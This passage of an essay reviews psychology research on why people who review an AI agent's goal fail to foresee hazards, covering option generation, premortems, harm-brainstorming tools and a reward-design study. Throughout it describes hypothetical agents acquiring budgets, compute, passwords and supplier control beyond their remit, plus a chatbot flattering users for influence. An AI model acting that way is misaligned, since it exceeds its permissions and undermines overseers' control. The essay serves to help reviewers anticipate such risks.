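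The first idea on a list can also steer the rest. Gettys and colleagues described an unknown place where people spend only a short time, which has unusual smells and is open only during business hours. If the researchers suggested that it might be a bakery, people tended to add restaurants, fruit stands and flower shops. If they suggested a dump, people tended to add chemical plants, sewage works and public toilets. The description was the same, but people had settled on a pleasant or an unpleasant kind of place and searched within it. Similarly, a manager who first worries that cheap goods will break may then think of other problems with the goods.

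A simple remedy was to ask people for a hypothesis that fitted the facts "for another reason". The bias almost disappeared among those who found one. However, people who thought of more places of the unfamiliar kind thought of fewer of the familiar kind, perhaps because they were willing to write down only a limited number. A reviewer who starts to think about computing budgets may therefore pay less attention to spoiled food.

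### More people, or a better memory

Other people's memories can help fill the gaps in one person's list. In one of the experiments with university courses, an individual's list had a 33.5 per cent chance of containing the right answer. Groups of four who discussed the problem reached 42.7 per cent, about what 1.8 people would achieve working separately. Merging the lists of four people who had worked alone raised the figure to 54 per cent, so reviewers of a goal would do well to write their own lists before they meet.

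The researchers also built a computer aid, based on the idea that people can often recognise a good answer that they could not recall. They asked many people which main subjects each course suggested, stored the answers, and had the computer display the subjects that fitted a student's whole set of courses. People could then add any they liked to their own lists. This raised the students' figure from 47.7 to 57 per cent and the curriculum advisers' from 50.6 to 60.3.

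Both remedies require someone to have the right idea, since even the aid could display only subjects that someone had already suggested. Neither would help with something that all the reviewers overlook.

### From cars to goals

None of these experiments involved AI goals, and there are reasons to think people reviewing goals would do worse than people thinking about cars.

Mechanics know what a dead battery looks like, but few people who review goals have seen a system acquire money or access it did not need. Since people who know more about a subject are less prone to the error, reviewers with almost no experience of instrumental hazards may be even less likely to notice that those hazards are missing than the students were to notice missing branches. This is an inference from the car experiments, which did not test it. An older study of people living on flood plains (Kates, 1962), which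 Slovic and colleagues quote, gives it some support. Kates blamed much of the difficulty of improving flood control on people's inability "to conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

Lack of experience would also weaken the best remedy, which is to generate more causes. The managers who reduced their error this way drew on what they already knew. A reviewer who knows of no instrumental hazards could spend another ten minutes on the list and add only more ways to order the wrong stock.

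Diagnosing a fault also differs from reviewing a goal in what starts the search. *Memory Constraints on Hypothesis Generation and Decision Making* (Thomas, Dougherty and Buttaccio, 2014) defines hypothesis generation as the process by which people explain patterns of data, and lists medicine, auditing and fault detection in nuclear power plants among the fields that depend on it. In these fields, people have symptoms or readings to explain. Gettys and colleagues estimated that people use two or three such facts as cues when they search their memories. Someone who reviews a goal in advance has no symptoms, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The main cues are the words of the goal, which give little indication of instrumental hazards.

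On the other hand, some reviewers have heard a lot about machines that turn the world into paperclips. Slovic and colleagues note that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine, and so make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. Their example is genetic engineering, where scientists raised remote dangers in public and soon regretted it. Someone who has just read Bostrom might therefore overestimate the risk of catastrophe, but it is less clear that the story would make them think of a spending limit or an old password.

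Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers a hazard tree for the purchasing agent, with the branch for acquiring resources and access removed, and asking how much of the risk belongs under "other". They could then compare the answers with those of people who saw the full tree, as Fischhoff and colleagues did with the car. They would need an agreed estimate of the real risks only if they also wanted to measure how accurate the answers were.

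## Which possibilities come to mind

The car experiments help explain why a short list feels complete, but not why one kind of hazard is missing from so many lists. People may overlook it because they think first of actions that are both common and good. Most warehouse managers have never seen anyone take over another team's computing budget, and few would approve of it.

### A second and a half to answer

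Suppose your car breaks down on the way to the airport. You might call a friend or take a taxi. You could also hijack a passing car, or give a stranger your car in exchange for a lift, but you probably wouldn't think of either. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) used problems like this to study what people treat as possible before they have time to reflect.

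Phillips describes the method in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*. Two groups judged whether 144 actions were possible for characters in short stories. Some actions were ordinary, and others were physically impossible (levitating to the airport), immoral (hijacking a car) or irrational (trading a car for a lift). One group had 1.5 seconds for each answer and the other had unlimited time. The group with unlimited time rarely called the immoral or irrational actions impossible, but the hurried group did so almost 40 per cent of the time. Time pressure made no real difference to judgments of the ordinary actions.

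*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* repeated the test with 192 people and 240 actions, and considered whether people in a hurry just say "no" more often or press buttons at random. In one story, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and realises that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. She could serve ice cream, lie about the cake or postpone the party for a month. Hurried people were again more likely to call the immoral and irrational actions impossible, but they were less likely to call the physically impossible ones impossible. A habit of saying "no" would not produce that second result. Random answers could produce both results, but they would also weaken the correlations between answers to related questions. Among five questions about whether an action was morally all right, the average correlation rose under time pressure, from 0.885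 to 0.970.

Watkins and Brandt (2019) also replicated the effect in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning they committed to the study plan before collecting the data. The effect varied with how immoral the action was. If it is weaker for minor wrongs, it may do little to stop reviewers from thinking of something like keeping an old password.

A manager with ten minutes to review a goal has to think of the possible dangers unaided, even though they would surely agree that "the agent takes over another team's computers" could happen if they read it. Experiments on what people come up with by themselves are therefore more relevant than experiments on how people judge possibilities they are given.

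### Common and good

In *What Comes to Mind* (2018), Bear, Bensinger and colleagues asked 100 people for the first number that came to mind for everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal. For television, the estimated average was 3.38 hours, the ideal was 1.63, and the first number was 2.87. The first number fell between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 quantities, more than expected by chance. The averages predicted the first numbers much better than the ideals did, but the ideals still had an effect.

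In a second experiment, 400 people learned about an invented hobby called "flubbing". They saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. Some participants read that doctors recommend as much flubbing as possible, and others read that too much is dangerous. Both groups saw the same amounts. When the researchers then asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind, the answers averaged 60.47 in the first group and 33.78 in the second. The groups' estimates of the average differed much less, at 49.48 and 40.77 minutes.

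Bear and colleagues tried adding commonness and goodness together to predict the answers, but multiplying them worked much better:

chance of coming to mind ∝ commonness × goodness + a small constant

In one version of the experiment, the amounts clustered around 45 minutes. When flubbing was healthy, the fitted model assigned a goodness of about 0.10 to 45 minutes and about 0.23 to 60 minutes. So 60 minutes should come to mind more often, even though it was about 40 per cent less common.

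Options that are both rare and bad come to mind much less often if commonness and goodness are multiplied rather than added. In an invented example, "ask suppliers for quotes" scores 0.8 for commonness and 0.9 for goodness in a manager's experience, while "take over another team's computing budget" scores 0.2 and 0.1. If the scores were added, asking for quotes would come to mind about six times as often as taking the budget. If they are multiplied, and we ignore the small constant, it comes to mind 36 times as often.

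Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and similarly concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely to occur and generally valuable. This default is sensible in everyday life. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that ordinary people want to be practical, and that calling immoral and irrational things impossible lets them concentrate on options worth their time. Bear and colleagues give robbing a bank as an example of an option too bad to be worth considering, but Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to rob one.

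Whether a possibility comes to mind probably depends on more than how common and how good it is. Nautilus' *Why did that come to mind* describes seven experiments by Tracey Mills and Jonathan Phillips, with more than 2,000 people, that suggest this.

### The worst possible dinner

Reviewers look for bad options, but good ones may still come to mind. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked people which meal they would least like someone to cook for them. They then asked for every meal that had come to mind, including those people had rejected at once. A second group did the same for the meal they would most like. People searching for the worst meal thought of foods they liked over six times as often as people searching for the best meal thought of foods they disliked.

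People may simply know more foods they like than foods they dislike. To avoid this problem, the researchers taught people how many points each month of the year was worth, then asked for the best or the worst month. Good months still came to mind more during the search for the worst month than bad months did during the search for the best. The researchers call this result preliminary because only one of their two runs gave a significant result.

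Both groups chose equally well from the options they had thought of, so the trouble was in which options came to mind. Similarly, a manager who never thinks of the computing budget might see the problem immediately if a colleague mentioned it.

Morris and colleagues explain these results with two kinds of value. People use a rough memory of how good options have been in the past to bring a few candidates to mind, then work out how good each would be in the present situation. In another experiment, people had to choose a dinner after imaginary dental surgery, avoiding foods that were moist or chewy or had seeds. Of the foods they thought of, 66 per cent were ones they generally liked more than average, but only 49 per cent were better than average for someone with those restrictions. That second figure rose to 85 per cent among the foods they finally chose.

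A simulation shows why this method is useful. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out the present value of one action takes one unit, and carrying one out takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action finds the best one but has time to carry it out only once. Unless past value was a perfect guide to present value, agents did best by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions.

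That suits someone who has to choose dinner every night better than someone who approves a goal once and may not get another chance to catch a mistake. A computer system that can evaluate options with little computation also has less reason to stop at 12.

### How to produce smiles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, made a related argument, which Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* sets out. As in Bostrom's example, the goal is to produce smiles, and someone expects the AI system to do it by making people happy. Regular doses of heroin would produce more smiles, and turning all matter within reach into tiny smiley faces would produce more still. The argument offers several reasons why the person might miss these alternatives:

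- People search for plans that they would be willing to carry out. Someone struggling with a stuck jar doesn't think of dynamite.
- The alternatives are weird. In human experience, people don't solve most problems with molecule-sized objects.
- The person notices that making people happy produces smiles and stops there, without asking whether anything else would produce more. They may be picturing a machine that makes smiles as a sort of hobby.

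Arbital calls this "psychologizing" and offers no experiments. The studies of dinners and flubbing give the first reason some support, since dynamite is neither a common nor a good way to open a jar. They don't explain why, as Arbital also observes, people often resist the alternative even after someone points it out. Arbital suggests this resistance comes from a habit of persuasion. An employee who wants a raise tells the boss that the raise will make the project more efficient, and people may similarly talk themselves into believing that the plan they like is the best way to achieve the machine's goal.

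The smiley faces are a perverse instantiation, and a very weird one. Buying a supplier is ordinary business, so weirdness does little to explain why the manager left it out. The third reason fits better, because the manager sees that careful ordering would keep the warehouse stocked cheaply and doesn't look for an even cheaper way.

### From dinner to the warehouse

Together, the experiments and Yudkowsky's argument suggest the following explanation for the gap in the manager's list:

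1. To predict what the agent will do, the manager imagines how a person like the manager would pursue the goal.
2. The options that come to mind are mostly common, acceptable and within one person's reach. The manager wouldn't consider negotiating with 400 suppliers in one night, for example.
3. The agent doesn't share all of these norms and limits, so it searches a wider set of options.
4. Some of the options in the wider set involve acquiring money, computing power, access or influence, because these help with most goals.
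5. The agent may therefore acquire things in ways that the manager never considered.

The second step has the most evidence, but that evidence comes from experiments in which people thought about meals, months and minutes. No one in these experiments reviewed a goal, so the first step is a guess. A reviewer might instead picture a careless employee or a robot from a film. The third step depends on the system. GPT-4o refused the plan in Russell's example to give everyone tumours, so at least some trained systems have learned human norms, but an agent can still work faster than a person and on more things at once.

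The explanation also can't be complete, because the manager did think of bad outcomes, such as broken goods and spoiled food. These are common mishaps, which may be why they came to mind. Some acquisitions, such as asking for a bigger budget, are neither rare nor wrong, so a manager may well think of them but leave them off the list because they don't look like failures. Imagination might even make such omissions more likely. *Imaginative Thought*, a 2026 overview, describes how imagining alternatives can make people see even completely unacceptable actions as neutral. A manager who imagines that the other team's computers sit idle overnight may stop seeing it as a hazard to take them over.

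Adults can ignore how good something is when the question calls for it. Kominsky and Knobe told children and adults whether a fictional tool was better when it was longer or shorter. Children leaned towards the best tool whatever the question, but adults ignored which length was better when asked to predict a randomly chosen tool. Judgments of what is possible seem to depend less on the question. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* (2025) found that children answered similarly whether asked what could happen or what had happened, and describes adults' judgments as similarly robust. So the wording of a review question may have more effect on which hazards people think of than on which ones they believe possible, which is some reason to hope that a good prompt could bring more hazards to mind.

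### Empire-builders

One difficulty with this explanation is that people know plenty about grabbing resources. Companies buy their competitors, and departments spend leftover money in March to avoid budget cuts in April. If common things come to mind easily, these examples should too.

People can also imagine others behaving badly. Arbital itself points out that a chess player who could think only of moves they liked would never see an opponent's attack coming. Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017) reports Phillips and Cushman's suggestion that people may switch between two systems. One, used for their own actions and for thinking about people close to them, leaves out immoral options. The other lets them consider wrongdoing by others, because "it would be a terrible idea to never consider the possibility" of something bad happening, as Phillips put it.

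One of the 40 items in Bear and colleagues' data is also consistent with the idea that a reputation for excess can outweigh the preference for good options, though one item proves little. People estimated that a "frat bro", a stereotypically hard-drinking American student, has an average of 11.12 drinks in a weekend, and that the ideal number is 6.63. The first number that came to mind averaged 15.64, which is further from the ideal than the estimated average is.

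People can imagine resource grabbing. A manager who pictured the purchasing agent as an ambitious rival could probably list a dozen examples, but it is unclear whether anyone pictures a stock-control program that way.

One reply to the objection is that people attribute empire-building to temperament, as Pinker did with stories of AI takeover, and so don't expect it from a tool. Arbital similarly suggests that people can easily imagine an AI that wants to kill them because it hates them, but have more trouble imagining a machine whose goal leads to an outcome no person would want.

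None of the experiments described here tests this reply. The closest is *Inverse option generation*, which reports four studies of what people infer when an uncommon option occurs to someone. If a friend planning dinner for a vegetarian couple thinks of penne alfredo, people conclude that the friend must love it. People might also reason from values to options, and not expect something that doesn't love owning things to think of buying a supplier. But the example is about a person, and in it people infer the value from the option. A direct test would give reviewers the same warehouse goal and permissions, tell half that an ambitious new employee will do the work and half that a program will, and count the acquisitions each reviewer lists.

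Films about power-hungry machines are some evidence against the reply, since audiences readily accept the motive. But films, like the paperclip story, may bring only the most dramatic cases to mind. Extremes do seem to come to mind more easily. When Morris and colleagues taught people the value of each month, people thought of the best months most often, but they also thought of the worst months more often than the middling ones.

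## Premortems and other prompts for imagining failure

If common and acceptable actions come to mind first, a manager may need a better question than "what could go wrong?" The psychologist Gary Klein's answer is the premortem, a meeting in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
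2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For the next few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons that would normally seem impolite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the group has a full record.
5. The project manager goes through the record afterwards, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

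One of Klein's examples is a project to give new algorithms to people who plan military air campaigns. A team member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The team added it, and the project succeeded.

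The people on that team had plenty of ideas but had kept quiet. The premortem made it acceptable to speak up, which Klein considers one of its main benefits. But a manager who reviews a goal alone has nobody to offend. To improve the warehouse list, a premortem would have to bring to mind a hazard that the manager had not thought of, which is harder than getting people to speak up.

### Thirty per cent more reasons

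Klein's article cites one study as evidence, a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as only possible. Klein writes that they found that imagining an event has already happened increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study did not assess the quality of the reasons, so it does not support the word "correctly".

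The stronger version has spread to the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), which represents contractors at US Department of Energy sites and recommended premortems to its members in 2017. Its *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* cites Klein's article for the claim that premortems increase the ability to identify risks by up to 30 per cent.

A gain of 30 per cent would be modest. The average person in Mehle's car study found 19 per cent of the possible causes on the merged list. If that person had found 30 per cent more causes, all sensible and new, the figure would have risen to about 25 per cent. The manager's list would grow from five lines to six or seven, and the 1989 result gives no reason to expect the extra lines to be about acquiring anything.

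### Confidence and hazards

Several later experiments tested the premortem itself, but some measured people's confidence in a plan rather than the problems they found. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a premortem. Others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or wrote a critique, and a control group did none of these. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list did.

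That is useful because people tend to be too sure that their lists are complete. However, after the students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. The increase may have been reasonable if the solutions were good, but it could also mislead a reviewer who fixes every problem on the list and forgets that the list may be incomplete.

A 2020 conference poster, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott's *Premortem*, compared imagining failure with imagining success. In the experiment, 53 students read a plan for dealing with a security breach at their university. The plan gave them five days to change their email passwords. Those who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. The researchers left it to future studies to examine the reasons and solutions that people come up with.

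*Problems with Premortems*, a 2021 poster by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Doing a premortem reduced overconfidence, but it also led people to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results.

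If managers do the same when imagining how an agent's goal could go wrong, they may write "the supplier went bankrupt" before "I gave the agent a company card with no limit". But the people in these studies were explaining their own failures and may have wanted to protect their pride. A manager might be willing to blame a program that somebody else built.

### Tests that looked at the reasons

The best evidence that premortems find important hazards comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which Collins describes in detail. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and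 plausibility, and counted those above 70 on both as "quality" risks.

The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks. Because the scenario came from a real project, the researchers could also check whether teams had thought of the serious, hard-to-predict problems that the original planners had missed. The premortem teams did better on this too, which is more convincing than a count of reasons because some of these problems had actually happened. But the engineers were reviewing a torpedo, which does not try to acquire more resources, so the study did not test whether premortems help people notice that danger.

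*Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes another comparison, which Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa ran in 2009 with 111 auditors from a large accounting firm. The premortem helped auditors identify more and better fraud risks than brainstorming did. Fraud resembles an instrumental hazard in that a clever fraud can leave the accounts looking healthy. However, the auditors knew they were looking for fraud, whereas the warehouse manager has not been warned to look for acquisitions.

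Other experiments measured performance or sorted the reasons by type. *Premortem light* (2016) describes a field test with officer cadets at Michigan Technological University. There were 48 cadets in that account and 52 in the final one. Small teams attempted six unfamiliar challenges, half of them after a quick premortem and half after their usual way of checking a plan. With the premortem, they made fewer errors, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer overall.

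Researchers at the same university also compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. Among 72 people working individually, the number of reasons and solutions they gave did not differ significantly between the two prompts. In another experiment, with 82 people and a more complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two prompts led to different kinds of reasons. For someone reviewing a goal, that matters more than the number, because it suggests that changing the wording can bring up a different part of the problem.

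EFCOG's data come from real projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear site in South Carolina. Staff there held 39 premortems and recorded 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per meeting. Project teams later looked for more risks by reviewing activities such as design, construction and testing one at a time. Of the 425 risks that reached the project registers, 313 (74 per cent) came from the premortems and the rest from the later reviews. The proportion of serious risks was about the same in both groups.

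The three-hour premortem found 74 per cent of the risks in the register. Its real coverage was probably lower, since the register cannot include risks that both reviews missed. However, EFCOG notes that the teams may have known more about their projects by the second review, so the comparison is a little unfair to the premortem.

Dickinson suggests repeating the exercise halfway through a project, as a "midmortem". This could work well for an AI agent, because by then the manager could look up what it has bought and which accounts it can open instead of imagining them.

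### Why people write before they talk

Klein has people write alone before anyone speaks, and EFCOG forbids talking at this stage, which can last up to 20 minutes. Keysor and colleagues cite a 1991 review by Mullen, Johnson and Salas that combined the results of many experiments and found that people produce fewer unique ideas when they brainstorm in groups than when they work separately. Similarly, in the university-course experiments by Gettys and colleagues, discussion groups produced fewer ideas than the merged lists of people who worked alone.

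*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes some of the causes. One is "production blocking", in which people have to wait because only one person can speak at a time. People also hold back ideas for fear of what colleagues will think, or leave the work to others.

Talking can still improve the quality of the ideas. *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* reports an experiment in which teams of auditors produced fewer ideas overall, but more good ideas about fraud, than individual auditors had before the meeting. Some of the good ideas first came up during the discussion. Keysor and colleagues compared individual and group premortems with 43 students and found no significant difference in confidence or understanding, but this doesn't show whether the groups lost any ideas.

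Reviewers can get both benefits by discussing their lists after merging them. EFCOG's guide also recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who may not share the team's blind spots. For the warehouse, this could be someone who has seen an AI agent collect passwords, or perhaps someone who once lost a computing budget.

### When the plan succeeds

A more basic weakness of using premortems to review goals is that they start from failure, while an agent that buys up its suppliers may fully achieve its goal. To explain why "keep the warehouse stocked at the lowest cost" failed, a manager will naturally imagine empty shelves or high bills and work back to their causes. Taking over another team's computing budget causes neither problem, and the agent could use the extra computing to make better forecasts, which could help prevent both.

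The usual premortem instructions make people more likely to overlook the dangers of resource acquisition. *Premortem* (2018), a worksheet from the American research organisation MITRE, tells people to imagine that it is two years later and their project has "utterly failed". EFCOG's facilitator describes a project that went far over budget and missed its deadline. An agent that acquires whatever it needs could finish early and under budget, so people imagining these failures may not think of it.

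"Failure" can have a broader meaning, though. In Klein's *The Pre-Mortem* (2003), an earlier version of the instructions, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees an embarrassing disaster, after which the team members no longer speak to each other or to outsiders. A manager wondering why the forecasting team had stopped speaking to them might well think of the computing budget. EFCOG's description also includes lawsuits, which could follow from an attempt to control a market. A premortem can therefore reveal an instrumental hazard if the leader describes the right disaster, but it is hard to choose that disaster on purpose without already having the hazard in mind.

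A small change to the prompt would help with this: "The target was met in full, and the result was a disaster. What happened?" The manager can no longer answer with empty shelves or high costs. Possible answers include:

- The agent signed exclusive contracts with every local supplier, and a regulator is investigating.
- It took so much computing time for its forecasts that another team missed a deadline.
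- Its cheapest supplier was using forced labour.
- It filled the shelves with screws, which counted as "stocked".

Only the first two are instrumental hazards. The third is a side effect of choosing a cheap supplier, and the fourth is a perverse instantiation. A manager could fill a page with answers like these without thinking of an acquisition. A narrower prompt would be "The target was met in full, and the agent now controls something we never meant it to have." This nearly gives away the answer, which would spoil an experiment but is fine in a review.

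The word "disaster" may also make people think of machines taking over the world and overlook the spending limit. The phrase "and we wish we had never switched it on" might produce more useful answers, though this is a guess.

None of the premortem experiments described above used either version of the new prompt. The closest they came was asking people to imagine success and explain it, rather than find the harm in it. Gandhi and colleagues found that people were more confident after imagining success than after a premortem. Klein also teaches a variation called the "Success Scan", which ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems* recommends for goal-driven planning. Imagining success may only reassure a reviewer unless the reviewer is also told that something went badly wrong.

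A small experiment could test whether the reworded prompt helps. Researchers could give two groups the same warehouse goal and the same list of the agent's permissions, use the ordinary premortem with one group and the reworded prompt with the other, and count how many people in each group mention an acquisition. If the true rates were one in ten with the ordinary premortem and three in ten with the reworded prompt, about 62 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

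### Asking developers to list harms

Researchers have also designed prompts for people who build AI systems. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) warned that developers' visions of the future were too limited to capture how complicated it would be, and noted that discussions of safety tend to focus on how to forecast failures. Regulators, meanwhile, were taking an interest in impact assessments, structured forms for considering how a system might affect people. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), each team in a classroom study filled out one of three such forms for an imaginary video chatbot or a version of it that interviews job candidates. The researchers concluded that the forms could help people imagine harms.

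Later tools used language models to suggest examples. AHA!, from 2023, writes short scenes in which an AI system harms particular groups of people. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes AHA!'s purpose as helping designers reflect on how a system's failures might affect different people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) continues this work with "sticky stories", meant to interest developers who do not already champion responsible AI (RAI).

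The experiment in *Farsight* (2024) came close to testing how people review a goal just by thinking about it. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues recruited 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts for language models. Each person first spent ten minutes, without help, listing the possible harms of an email tool meant to "shorten and improve a user's email". They then practised on a different system with one of three aids, and finally spent another ten minutes listing the possible harms of a program that summarises articles, again without help.

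Two of the aids were versions of Farsight, which shows people examples from news of past AI incidents, along with uses and harms suggested by a language model. The third was a document that combined Microsoft's guide to modelling harms with a list of 20 types of harm. After a few minutes with the full version of Farsight, people listed an average of 2.42 more harms than they had at the start. The average increase was 3.00 with the lighter version, but with the document the number of harms fell slightly, by 0.14.

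It is less clear whether the additional harms were important. Seven raters scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and none of the aids significantly changed the average scores. The raters also barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Before using the aids, most people began their search for harms with ways the system might fail, such as a wrong summary or made-up facts. One person described having had "a very engineering or a very broad feature perspective". After using the aids, more people began with who would use the system and for what. Farsight also led more of them to consider knock-on harms, including harms from a system that works perfectly, such as a student using it to cheat.

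This is encouraging for the reworded premortem because it shows that people can learn to look for harm that comes from success. But in the cheating example, the student misbehaves, not the system. The researchers found six common approaches, based on failures, uses, high-stakes uses, deliberate misuse, people affected indirectly and knock-on harms. None starts with what the system itself might acquire to do its job. That was sensible, since an email summariser with no bank account or passwords has little chance to acquire anything. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same people would overlook the hazard in an agent that has a bank account and passwords.

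### What the newer tools suggest

Govers and colleagues tested group reviews in ten workshops with 54 people. Teams considered either a chatbot companion or a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Some teams had an AI assistant built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. For the chatbot, teams with the assistant listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80, and outside raters judged the assisted teams' risks more plausible and more severe. For the kidney system, teams with the assistant listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42, with no significant difference in plausibility or severity.

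The human teams tended to identify societal and long-term risks, while the assistant mostly suggested risks related to the model's capabilities. People also preferred to come up with their own ideas before asking the assistant for help, and some became less critical of its suggestions when time was short.

One method in the workshops resembled the reworded premortem. In a "futures wheel", a team assumes that something has happened, in this case that chatbot companions have become mainstream, and asks what happens next. The team then asks the same question about each consequence, building three rings of effects around the starting point. The exercise starts from the product's success and leaves people free to find the harm in it.

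Raters scored the plausibility of the chatbot risks on a five-point scale. The average was 3.69 in the first ring, 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third, compared with 3.72 for teams that had only a blank canvas. Severity hardly changed from ring to ring. The best score, 4.03, went to teams that imagined what a particular user would see, say and feel. Following consequences outwards may lead people to less believable harms, or to harms that only sound less believable to a rater who hasn't followed the chain.

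The assistant's instructions have a more worrying limitation. They list six types of harm for it to use:

- discrimination and hate speech
- dangerous information
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from the way people interact with computers
- environmental and economic harms

When a team asks for a hint, the assistant also looks for gaps in areas such as privacy, hackers, regulation and bias. Neither list includes a system that acquires money, computing power or access. The teams are much like the students who saw a fault tree without the ignition branch, except that the teams also have an assistant that seems to be checking their work for gaps.

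Acquiring influence is a partial exception. Govers and colleagues gave teams "sycophantic relationships with the companion" as an example of how specific a risk should be. A chatbot that flatters people to keep them talking gains influence over them, so sycophancy could be an instrumental hazard, depending on the chatbot's goal. People are familiar with flattery, which may make this hazard easier to think of than a system capturing a computing budget.

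Govers and colleagues scored the risks for qualities such as plausibility and novelty, and Wang and colleagues scored theirs for likelihood and severity. Both experiments provide evidence about how people search for harms, but neither gave people an agent's goal along with a list of its permissions, and the scores don't measure how often reviewers overlook the danger of a system acquiring resources.

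Tang and colleagues built RiskLens, a tool that suggests past incidents that might be relevant to a new product. It draws on 2,034 recorded incidents, which could help reviewers who have never seen an agent misbehave. A language model describes each product and incident by eight features, including the technology, the field of use and the kind of user. The tool then ranks incidents by how well their features and written descriptions match the product's. In tests judged by another language model, its suggestions beat those of a simpler system 86.2 per cent of the time.

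Tang and colleagues also had 21 people familiar with AI try the tool. The researchers added 13 more features based on the participants' comments, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and the win rate rose to 91.4 per cent. These figures measure which suggestions a model preferred, so they don't show that reviewers found more of the real hazards.

None of the original eight features records what a system can buy or which accounts it can open. A purchasing agent would therefore match other shopping and stock-control products more readily than the coding agent that mined cryptocurrency, unless the written descriptions were similar. Adding a feature for the system's permissions could help, most of all for reviewers who don't yet know to worry about permissions.

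## Thirty experts write a reward function

Even with a good prompt, reviewers have to think of each hazard themselves, and researchers rarely have a complete list to check their answers against. Checking is easier with a reward function for a small simulated world, because a computer can work out which behaviour earns the most reward, and researchers can compare that behaviour with what the function's writer wanted.

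In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to write a reward function. All 30 knew reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were PhD students, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. They were experts in that they had studied or used the method, but probably few had worked in it for long.

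The task was a game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

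Participants chose a numerical reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents during a one-hour session.

The participants could safely have given a reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 for everything else, which matches the aim of the game. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, but 97 per cent of the participants added some guidance, such as a bonus for not being thirsty.

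Booth and colleagues then computed the optimal policy for each submission. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53 per cent) rewarded something other than the task. To pass, a policy had to keep the agent fed for as many steps as the policy computed from the safe answer did, so the failures may include some near misses. Others failed completely, including one whose optimal policy was to drink water for ever.

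### Why it can pay never to eat

The main cause was that 83 per cent of the participants used a method that sounds reasonable, judging how good each state was and choosing numbers to match. But the algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a slightly worse state can earn more in total if the agent can stay in it longer. Only 30 per cent of the participants mentioned this.

Consider these invented rewards:

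- hungry and thirsty: −1
- only hungry: 0.7
- only thirsty: 1
- neither: 1

These reward functions look sensible. Being fed earns the most, being both hungry and thirsty earns the least, and being only hungry earns some credit because the agent is ready to eat.

To estimate what the agent will do, suppose that thirst arrives exactly ten steps after each drink, that later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and that the game has no time limit. Each action earns the reward for the state it leads to. An agent that stays by the water is then only hungry for ten steps out of eleven, and hungry and thirsty for one:

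(10 × 0.7 − 1) / 11 ≈ 0.55 per step.

If the food is three steps away, an agent that travels to eat takes one step to drink (0.7), walks three steps to the food (2.1), eats seven times (7), and walks three steps back, hungry and thirsty (−3):

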